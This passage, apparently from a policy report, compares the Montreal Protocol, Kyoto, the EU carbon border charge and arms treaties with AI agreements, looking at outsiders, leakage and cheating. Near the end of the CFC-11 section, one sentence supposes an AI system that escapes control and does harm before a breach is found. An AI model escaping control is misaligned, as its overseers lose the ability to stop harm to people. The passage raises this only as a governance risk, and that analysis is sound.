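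A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have built its own CFC plants and sold the gases, and refrigerators containing them, to members. The parties blocked this trade in Article 4 of the treaty. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the original wording, which required each party to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. The parties would then list products that contained CFCs and ban imports of those too. They also promised to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-parties and to offer no new subsidies for such exports. The 1987 text required only developing-country members to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties. The amended text extends that ban to every party from 1 January 1993.

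Because the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) restricted trade with non-members, a country outside it lost customers and suppliers each time another country joined. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that such trade sanctions turn the decision to join into a coordination game, in which every country prefers to join if enough others do. A minimum-participation clause helped the treaty past a tipping point like the one in the model of ten developers. The treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it.

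Article 4 also let the parties exempt a non-member from the sanctions if it met all the treaty's limits and submitted data to prove it, so a country could avoid the penalty without joining. The amended article treats a party as a non-member for any substance whose limits it has not accepted, so each time the parties added a chemical, they could put the same pressure on members that hesitated.

Negotiators still use the idea. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note on a possible treaty to end plastic pollution, recommends considering trade rules to give outsiders a reason to join and to prevent free riding.

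#### Paying the countries that had little reason to join

Developing countries had released few CFCs and wanted cheap refrigerators. The treaty gave those that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year an extra ten years to comply. This was not enough for China and India, so in 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries would pay the added cost of giving up CFCs. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

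Barrett argues that these payments moved the problem of cooperation from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs. In the coalition model, founders who pay others to join are tempted to leave, but the founders of the Montreal Protocol were less tempted because they paid little and had a great deal to gain.

The United States might have cut CFCs without any treaty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), reports the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate that the cuts the Montreal Protocol required would cost the country $21 billion. The United States would gain about $1.4 trillion if it made the cuts alone, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and about $3.6 trillion if everyone took part. The benefit of acting alone was therefore about 65 times the cost, and under the coalition model, such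 a country needs no agreement to act.

Substitutes kept the cost of giving up CFCs low. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making the gases. It expected to sell the replacements, and rules that forced every producer to switch at once would create a market for them. Once the new chemicals were on sale, countries outside the agreement could buy them too, which made joining cheaper.

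It is hard to say how much of the success came from the trade controls. They took effect while substitutes were getting cheaper and the fund was starting to pay, and no large country stayed out long enough to show what would have happened without them. The controls probably mattered least for the United States and most for smaller countries that hoped to sell to members. The controls would have been much harder to agree on if the largest economies had wanted to keep using CFCs.

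### Cheating that showed up in the air

By 2009 every country had joined the Montreal Protocol, and from 2010 the treaty banned almost all CFC production. This tested whether countries could enforce the rules at home, since factories can violate a treaty their country has joined.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam, was falling about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. A simple atmospheric model implied that annual emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes.

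CFC-11 breaks down only in the stratosphere, so a change in how air circulates there could also have slowed the decline. Montzka and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of fresh emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, as expected if emissions in the north had risen. After 2012, but not before, autumn air at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii that was rich in CFC-11 was also rich in other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Detailed simulations suggested that changes in circulation could explain at most half of the apparent rise in emissions.

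Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but to explain the rise in emissions they would have had to leak about twice as fast as they did 15 years earlier. The team thought that improbable and concluded that someone was making the gas without reporting it.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park et al., 2019) traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern mainland China, using measurements from one station in South Korea and one in Japan. Emissions there were about 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise, and there were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

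China inspected its factories, and emissions fell quickly, as later measurements show.

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 69,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Inspectors found much less illegally made CFC-11 than the measurements implied. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 10 of the 1,172 companies inspected had used any, and that inspectors seized 29.9 tonnes, less than 0.5% of a single year's extra emissions from eastern China.

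Liu and colleagues think earlier work overestimated the secret production. They modelled how long buildings and appliances last and what happens to their foam afterwards. Without any illegal production, their model gives emissions of 43,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2018, with a range of 26,000 to 56,000. At the top of that range, illegal production would account for only about 13,000 of the measured 69,000 tonnes. But global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year, which old buildings are unlikely to have caused. Factories stopping production after inspections are a more likely cause, so some illegal production seems very likely, even if its amount remains in dispute.

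The treaty's paperwork missed the cheating. WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes mandatory licences for importing and exporting these chemicals, but a licence does little about gas that one factory makes and another in the same country puts into foam. Scientists caught the cheating because the gas mixes through the atmosphere, where other countries can measure it without anyone's permission. Even so, about five years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and the 2018 announcement.

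### Kyoto and the countries it did not bind

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, joined without any obligation to cut. The US Senate had voted 95–0 in July 1997 against any treaty of that kind, and President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must simultaneously attract countries, make them comply and require deep cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. He compares each country's limit with its 2005 emissions to show how unevenly the burden fell. The figures below are relative to a base year, usually 1990, and exclude changes in land use and forestry.

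| Country | Limit | Emissions in 2005 | Distance from limit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% | 54.7 below |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% | 28.7 below |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −14.8% | 2.3 below |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% | 12.9 above |
| United States (never ratified) | −7% | +16.3% | 23.3 above |
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% | 31.3 above |

Russia and Ukraine were far below their Kyoto Protocol emissions limits because their economies had collapsed after 1990. They could sell the unused allowances, which critics called "hot air", to countries that were over their limits. A buyer could then comply without anyone emitting less than they otherwise would have.

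Kyoto had a minimum-participation clause too, and it gave Russia a great deal of power. The treaty would take effect only when ratifying industrialised countries accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had about 36% and Russia about 17%, so without both only about 47% remained. Once the United States had refused to ratify, Russia could block the treaty alone. Canada and Japan, Barrett writes, worried about losing industry to countries without limits and insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests and soils absorb before they would ratify. These credits helped the treaty gain members but made its cuts smaller.

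Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011, when it was far over its emissions limit and its government estimated that buying enough allowances would cost about C$14 billion. A country that missed its limit had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving or by refusing a limit for that period.

Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel. After WTO panels ruled against the tariffs, the rules allowed the European Union to retaliate, and it chose targets such as citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones would have begun. The threat was credible because retaliating also suited the EU. The United States never considered leaving the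 WTO because membership was too valuable.

#### Offers that nobody matched

European governments tried several times to draw other countries in with conditional commitments. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy, on condition that other rich countries adopted one. They refused, and it dropped the tax. At Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same, but they rejected the offer and it settled for 8%. In 2007 the EU promised to cut emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30% if other industrialised countries agreed to match it. Barrett, writing in 2008, expected little from the 30% offer.

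One-sided promises did no better when nothing enforced them. After a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global emissions by 2005, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut their own emissions by that much, and none did. These cases are discouraging for AI companies that hope rivals will slow down if they offer to do so. However, a company that fears its own system might ruin it has more to gain from restraint than the European countries did.

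### How much the cuts leaked

The fear that drove much of this bargaining was emissions leakage, which economists measure with the same ratio that compared AI accidents inside and outside a rule:

leakage rate = rise in outsiders' emissions caused by the policy ÷ fall in insiders' emissions caused by the policy.

If members of a climate agreement cut emissions by 100 million tonnes and non-members emit 14 million more as a result, the leakage rate is 14% and global emissions fall by 86 million tonnes. Emissions can leak because factories in member countries lose business to countries without limits. They can also leak through fuel prices, since members that burn less coal and oil make both cheaper for everyone else.

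Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) describe their paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, as the first evaluation of Kyoto's leakage based on what had actually happened. For each pair of trading countries, they estimated the carbon dioxide that the exporter emitted in making the goods the importer bought, including emissions from parts and materials. They then used a gravity equation, which predicts trade from the size of two countries and the barriers between them, to estimate how that carbon changed when only one of the countries had a Kyoto limit. An earlier version of the study, described in their VoxEU column, covered 12 sectors in 38 countries from 1995 to 2005.

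Kyoto limits raised the carbon embodied in bound countries' imports from unbound countries by about 8%. Emissions per unit of those imports rose by about 3%, so most of the increase came from importing more goods and the rest from importing dirtier ones.

The 8% measures the growth of one flow of trade and does not compare it with the cuts at home, so it is not a leakage rate. In a set of slides, Felbermayr (2018) examines the cuts at home by comparing countries' emissions in 1995–2000 with those in 2004–2007. Countries chose whether to accept Kyoto limits, and those that expected easy cuts may have been more willing to do so, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. Felbermayr therefore uses membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries accepted limits. Governments that like multilateral treaties tend to join both, but joining a court should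 not by itself change a country's emissions.

*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012) estimates that the Kyoto Protocol cut domestic emissions by about 7% in the countries it bound. It finds no detectable reduction in their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from producing a country's imports and exclude those from producing its exports.

If the footprint did not change at all, extra net imports of carbon cancelled the whole cut at home. The trade estimate suggests a smaller offset. Suppose a country's imports from unbound countries contain carbon equal to 20% of its domestic emissions. An 8% rise in those imports adds 1.6 percentage points, about a quarter of a 7-point cut. The footprint also reflects lost exports, which could account for some of the difference, and footprints might have fallen by too little for the method to detect.

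The data end in 2007, and Kyoto's limits applied only from 2008, so the studies measure policies that governments adopted in advance. China also joined the WTO in December 2001, and its exports to nearly everyone grew. The studies allow for this by comparing importers with and without limits, but China's growth may not have affected both groups equally.

#### Forecasts and the European carbon market

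Before they had data, economists estimated leakage by simulating economies. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 310 estimates from 25 such studies and found that leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. A charge on carbon at the border lowered the average to 6%. A few models produced much higher estimates, including one by Babiker (2005) in which leakage reached 130%, so the policy raised global emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr point out that models like these are sensitive to their assumptions.

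The best test of the forecasts has been the EU's carbon market. Since 2005 power stations and large factories have had to hand in a permit for each tonne they emit. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked at trade in European manufactured goods and found no evidence that the market had caused leakage. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed more than a thousand multinational companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no sign that they had moved emissions out of Europe.

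An example with invented numbers shows why companies stayed. A steel mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and shipping steel from a country without emissions limits costs €40 a tonne. The table gives the carbon cost per tonne of steel.

| Permit price | Mill buys all its permits | Mill gets 90% of its permits free |
|---|---|---|
| €7 | €14 | €1.40 |
| €80 | €160 | €16 |

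Only the mill that buys every permit at €80 pays more for permits than shipping would cost. European permits cost less than €10 in most years from 2012 to 2017, and industries facing foreign competition received most of theirs free. Moving production also means abandoning a plant that took years to build, along with its workers and suppliers.

The measurements would also miss a fall in world fuel prices, which the simulations include, although they would show a factory moving. So the European results do not refute the forecasts. They show that a mild policy with generous protection for insiders displaced little industry, but they are much weaker evidence of what a strict one would do.

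### The EU's charge at the border

A mill that gets free permits can still profit by cutting its emissions and selling the spare ones, but the price of its steel hardly reflects the carbon, so builders have little reason to use less steel. The EU is therefore replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. After a trial period in which importers only reported emissions, the definitive phase began on 1 January 2026. The mechanism covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

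Importers must buy certificates at the EU permit price for the emissions from producing their goods, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. If EU permits cost €80 and the exporting country charges €10, the steel in the example would face a charge of €140 a tonne. This full rate will not apply until 2034, when the last free permits end. In 2026 domestic producers still get 97.5% of their free permits and importers receive a matching reduction, so steel from a foreign mill as clean as the EU's benchmark would face a charge of about €4 a tonne. Importers will start buying certificates for 2026 in February 2027, and it is too early to measure the charge's effect on trade or emissions.

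Barrett set out the case for such a charge, and its weaknesses, in 2008. The charge removes the advantage that foreign producers gain from having no limits, but it does not stop free riding. It also requires an estimate of the carbon emitted in making each product, and two identical steel beams can have very different footprints depending on where the electricity came from. An exporter can exploit this by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Unlike the full version Barrett describes, the EU charge does not refund its own exporters for the carbon price they paid at home.

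Russia began a WTO dispute over the EU's carbon border charge in May 2025, and India has repeatedly called the charge an unfair trade barrier. The EU promised the United States more flexible treatment in a joint statement in August 2025. Britain plans its own charge from January 2027. Countries that price carbon themselves can keep revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. In 2025, China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey passed a law providing for a carbon market. Both countries also had other reasons, so it is unclear how much the EU charge influenced them.

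### What carries over to AI

Parties to the Montreal Protocol could block CFC imports at the border. The closest equivalent for AI is a rule on who may sell in a market, such as the EU's AI Act. The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Much of what AI produces raises the same problem. An imported program or drug shows no reliable trace of the model that helped design it, so a country cannot easily tax or ban products made with AI from outside an agreement.

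Knowledge is even harder to stop than steel. Customs officials can weigh steel and ask for its emissions record, but a training method can spread through a published paper or an engineer who changes jobs. Each tonne of displaced steel also needs a furnace, while one copied set of model weights can serve any number of users, given enough chips.

The European carbon market offers AI regulators only limited reassurance. Training a frontier model needs data centres and power supplies that take years to build, so the cost of moving should slow the displacement of training, as it did for steel mills. But customers can switch to a foreign model in a day. Chips could also follow the same pattern as fuel, where lower demand in some countries reduces the price and increases use elsewhere. If American companies bought fewer chips during a pause, more would be left for others, unless export controls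 kept those chips from outsiders.

Limits on CFCs also differ from limits on AI capability because CFCs had substitutes. Other chemicals did the same job, so the limits did not restrict refrigeration. Capability has no such substitute, because it is what customers pay for. A cheap safety method that left an AI system just as useful could spread as the CFC substitutes did, and developers outside the agreement might adopt it without any pressure.

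Barrett advised dividing the climate problem into separate agreements, each with the best enforcement available. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have since done this for hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that often replaced CFCs and that Kyoto had grouped with carbon dioxide. The amended Article 4 extends the ban on trade with non-parties to hydrofluorocarbons. Most governments already want a ban on helping to make biological weapons but do not want limits on the pace of development, so AI negotiators could likewise put the two in separate agreements.

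The CFC-11 episode is the least encouraging comparison for AI. Scientists discovered the cheating because the gas reached their instruments in Hawaii, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. Ozone damage also builds up slowly. About six years of production in breach of the treaty will add less than 2.5% to the chlorine that other gases put into the atmosphere, provided it does not resume. An AI developer that broke a limit for six years could advance the frontier many times, and a system that escaped control could do harm before inspectors found the violation.

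## Arms control agreements that left some powers out

A country that stays out of a climate treaty adds to a shared problem, but one that stays out of an arms treaty can also threaten the members, which gives them a further reason to leave if it grows stronger. Governments that see AI as a source of military power have the same worry. Governments have still signed arms agreements that did not bind their rivals or that limited only some weapons, and a few of those agreements lasted for decades.

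### Battleships, cruisers and an escape clause

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, those three countries, France and Italy agreed to abandon their building programmes for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and to cap the total tonnage of replacements. The treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924), sets the caps at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

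Japan accepted a limit of 60% of the American tonnage. Moderates there feared the cost of an arms race, and the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw a military advantage, because the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, making it less of a threat in the Pacific. A country in second place can therefore gain from a limit that keeps it there, if the leader would otherwise pull further ahead.

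According to *Washington Naval Treaty* (2019), an online summary, the treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number. Navies responded by building cruisers of just that size, and a conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them because Britain and the United States could not agree on terms. The same countries kept competing, but in cruisers instead of battleships. A cruiser cost much less than a battleship, so the treaty probably still saved money.

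The London Naval Treaty of 1930 tried to close the gap. Its first article, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces, barred the signatories from building replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. Britain, the United States and Japan also accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy refused that part. Britain could not ignore the French and Italian navies, so the treaty included an escape clause. If one of the three decided that new construction by a country outside these limits had materially affected its security, it could increase its own tonnage after telling the other two how much it needed and why. The other two could then increase theirs in proportion.

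OpenAI's clause about rivals that release high-risk systems without safeguards has the same purpose. The naval clause also set in advance how far the other members could respond, which made it less likely that one country's exception would end the whole agreement.

The Washington naval treaty system failed because Japan, one of its members, left. Japan had demanded naval equality, the others refused, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a replacement in which one limit depended on acceptance by Japan and Italy. According to the text in the National Library of New Zealand, guns on capital ships were limited to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the Washington signatories failed to accept it by 1 April 1937.

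Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit on battleship guns, so the limit rose to 16 inches. The Americans switched their next battleships to 16-inch guns, but Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new class and had to keep them. Japan then built the Yamato, a ship of about 65,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The conditional limit let the remaining members respond without abandoning the treaty, but it did not restrain Japan. Britain, which had acted on the lower limit first, was left with the smallest guns.

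### Nuclear fallout without France and China

Limits on nuclear testing began with a voluntary moratorium, much like the pledges of AI companies. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, citing the French tests among its reasons, and two months later set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, equal to about 50 million tons of TNT.

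The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, because the two superpowers could not agree how many inspections they needed to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. France and China refused to sign. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so from its first test in 1964 until 1980.

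Estimates by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation show how much this mattered.

| Country | Total energy of its atmospheric tests | Position after 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 247 megatons | Bound |
| United States | 154 megatons | Bound |
| Britain | 8 megatons | Bound |
| China | 21 megatons | Not bound |
| France | 10 megatons | Not bound |

Nearly all of the French and Chinese total came after the treaty, about 31 megatons in 17 years, or 7% of the yield of all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about a twentieth of the natural background. By the end of the century it had dropped by about 95%. Part of that drop came from old fallout decaying and settling, but the dose could not have kept falling if the superpowers had continued testing as they did in 1961 and 1962.

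Each atmospheric nuclear test adds to total fallout, and the three countries that had caused almost all of it joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France and China stayed out, but they did not test more because others had stopped. They were testing to build their own arsenals and would have done so anyway, so the leakage rate was close to zero. Both later stopped testing in the atmosphere as well. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the next year France, which had by then learned to test underground, announced that it would move its tests there.

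The Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, where they released less fallout. A rule that made AI companies hold models for longer before release would similarly reduce some of the harm from releases but do little to slow the development of more capable models.

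### Two parties and a growing third

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. They gave up all their nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by 1991 had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases, and for 13 years each kept a team stationed outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty did not limit missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

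The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but only for the United States and the Soviet Union. This hardly mattered to either party at the time, because China had few missiles in that range. In 2007 the United States and Russia called on other countries to join. China had a strong reason to refuse, since it would have had to destroy most of its missiles while the Americans kept theirs on ships and aircraft. In 2017 Harry Harris, the head of US Pacific Command, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

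In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later it tested a ground-launched missile that flew more than 500 km.

The United States gave Russia's alleged violation as its official reason for leaving the INF Treaty, but President Trump had also named China when he announced the plan in October 2018. Historians will argue about how much each mattered, but either would have strained the treaty. Even if Russia had complied perfectly, American commanders in the Pacific would still have wanted the kind of missiles that China had. The United States might have spent longer trying to bring Russia back into compliance if China had been weak.

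The treaty lasted 31 years, and for most of that time Europe was free of an especially dangerous kind of missile that could reach its target within minutes. An agreement between the two leaders can therefore be worth having even if it won't survive the rise of a third. An AI agreement among American companies would have the same weakness if Chinese developers drew level, and the estimates that put the American lead at four to nine months suggest that it would last far less than 31 years.

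### The treaty that divided the world in two

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, bound its members unequally. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes a bargain in which the five recognised nuclear states would work towards disarmament and help the other members obtain peaceful nuclear technology, while the others promised never to seek nuclear weapons. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". Cohere's chief executive made much the same complaint about the leading American AI companies in 2026.

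India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, countries that sold nuclear equipment formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. From 1992 the group generally refused major sales to any country that did not open all its nuclear sites to inspection, including countries outside the treaty. These controls didn't stop Pakistan, which used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. In 2008 the group exempted India from the inspection requirement.

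#### Did the treaty prevent anything?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but nine have them today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. Supporters say the treaty has limited the spread by providing information that makes cheating riskier and by influencing politics within member countries.

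A count of nuclear-armed states does not capture every failure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, only three years after announcing its withdrawal, so it had done much of the work as a member. Iraq also ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

A bigger difficulty is that countries chose whether to join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 countries consider the treaty and 10 of them want the bomb. The other 90 join. Of the 10, five join and cheat, and five stay out. If the treaty has no effect on anyone, about 5% of members will pursue the bomb and 100% of non-members will. Comparing the two groups would make a useless treaty look extremely effective. Felbermayr faced the same problem with the countries that accepted Kyoto limits.

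Statistical studies have not settled whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. Political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 quantitative studies, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's 2016 paper on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tried to correct for selection. It estimated each country's underlying attitude to nuclear restraint from its other treaty commitments, then compared members with non-members of similar attitudes. Members were still less likely to pursue the bomb. This is better evidence than a raw comparison, but it cannot rule out causes that change at the same time as membership. A country that receives an American promise of protection may lose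 interest in the bomb and join the treaty in the same few years, and the method would then attribute the promise's effect to the treaty.

Voluntary AI agreements will raise the same question, because the companies most willing to admit outside evaluators may be those with the fewest problems to hide. If signatories of the White House accord have fewer serious incidents than other developers, that alone will not show that the accord made them safer.

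### Landmines and the countries that kept them

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is much closer to an AI rule that leaves out the strongest developers. Members may not use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* counted 166 members and 31 non-members in late 2025. The non-members included the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which together held about 45 million mines.

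Even so, trade in mines nearly stopped. Nine countries outside the treaty, including those five, announced moratoriums on exports. The campaign began publishing annual reports in 1999 but did not conclusively document a transfer between states until November 2024, when the United States announced that it would send mines to Ukraine. The treaty was not the only cause, because the American moratorium dated from 1992, before the treaty existed. The campaign attributes the end of the trade to the wider movement against mines and to the stigma that the treaty created. At least 29 countries expressed concern about the shipments to Ukraine.

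Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Outsiders' stocks also seem to have fallen, from about 160 million in 1999 to perhaps less than 50 million, but most of that fall may be a correction to an old estimate. The campaign once put China's stock at 110 million, and in 2014 China gave a figure of less than five million. This revision accounts for at least 105 million of the fall of roughly 110 million. The campaign does not know whether China counted each mine inside containers that scatter many of them.

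#### Casualties fell, then rose

The campaign's yearly count covers people killed or injured by mines and by other explosives left over from war, such as unexploded shells. Its earlier reports put the total at about 25 a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013.

| Year | Recorded casualties | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | about 9,000 | 25 |
| 2013 | about 3,300 | 9 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 17 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 19 |

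The long fall coincided with both the treaty and the end of several wars, so the treaty's share is uncertain. Mine clearance is the easiest result to credit to the treaty. In 2024, members declared 1,115 square kilometres of land safe and destroyed at least 105,640 mines in the process. The United States, although not a member, was one of the three largest donors to this work, along with Germany and the European Union. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that a later US freeze on foreign aid disrupted programmes around the world. An outsider can therefore do much to support a treaty's purpose without accepting its limits, but it can also withdraw that support suddenly.

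Two countries outside the treaty account for much of the recent rise in casualties. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar in 2025 and 1,602 for Syria, together half the world total. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents lay mines. In Syria, people have been returning to contaminated land since the Assad government fell. Armed groups are also outside the treaty, since only states can join. Improvised mines, which such groups often make, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type of device. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020.

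#### The members that left

The treaty lost its first members after Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025, citing regional security, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. According to The National, Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers and has raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. The purchase would give Poland a bigger stock than any country except Russia, and would equal more than a quarter of all the mines members have destroyed since the treaty began. Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028.

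Finland had never relied fully on the landmine ban. It joined only in 2012, and by 2024 it was keeping 15,509 mines for training and research, more than any other member.

Ukraine could not leave so easily, because under the treaty a country's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. It declared a suspension instead, which the treaty does not allow either. The 2026 edition of the Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine was making and using mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped from drones.

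Other countries are still joining the treaty. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon became the 162nd member on 1 May 2026, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026). The treaty has kept almost all its members, but it has lost several of those with the strongest military reason to want mines. This is another example of the selection problem, in which a ban looks strong while most of its members do not expect to need the weapon, and is tested only when some of them do.

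### Where restraint paid off anyway

The outsiders made up very different shares of the problem in each case, and the members' reasons for restraint differed too.

| Agreement | Outsiders, or what stayed free | What improved | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Smaller warships; from 1930, French and Italian ones | Battleship building stopped for years | Japan, an insider, demanded equality |
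| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | France and China; underground tests | Fallout fell sharply | Little; both outsiders stopped testing in the air |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All other countries; missiles on ships and aircraft | 2,692 missiles destroyed | Alleged Russian cheating; China's growing arsenal |
| NPT, 1970 | India, Israel and Pakistan | Probably fewer nuclear states | Holdouts built weapons; North Korea left |
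| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and others | Less trade; cleared land; fewer casualties until the 2010s | Russia's war in Ukraine |

The test ban and the mine ban reduced harm even though several major powers stayed out, because most members benefited from their own restraint whatever outsiders did. A country that clears its fields protects its farmers even if Russia keeps 26 million mines in storage. Superpowers that stopped testing in the air spared their populations from fallout and could still test underground. Most members gave up little security by joining, and the mine ban began to lose members when staying in meant giving up more.

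The naval and INF treaties limited weapons that each side wanted mainly because the other had them. Such limits are worth keeping only while rivals match them or stay weak. Japan's growing ambitions broke the naval agreement, and China's growing arsenal helped to end the INF Treaty.

AI measures also divide along this line. A developer that contains its agents during tests avoids break-ins and lawsuits whether or not its rivals do the same, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest. Protecting model weights also helps a developer acting alone, since it keeps outsiders from catching up by theft. A cap on capability is closer to a cap on battleship tonnage, because it puts the developers it binds at a greater disadvantage as others advance. Five treaties are a small sample, though, and a measure can move from one group to the other, as mines did for Poland, where they seemed nearly worthless in 2012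 but essential in 2025.

Keeping dangerous model weights out of circulation is a weakest-link problem, and its closest parallel in arms control is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty has survived three determined holdouts partly because warheads, unlike published models, do not spread from one country to others by themselves.

### Missile silos and training runs

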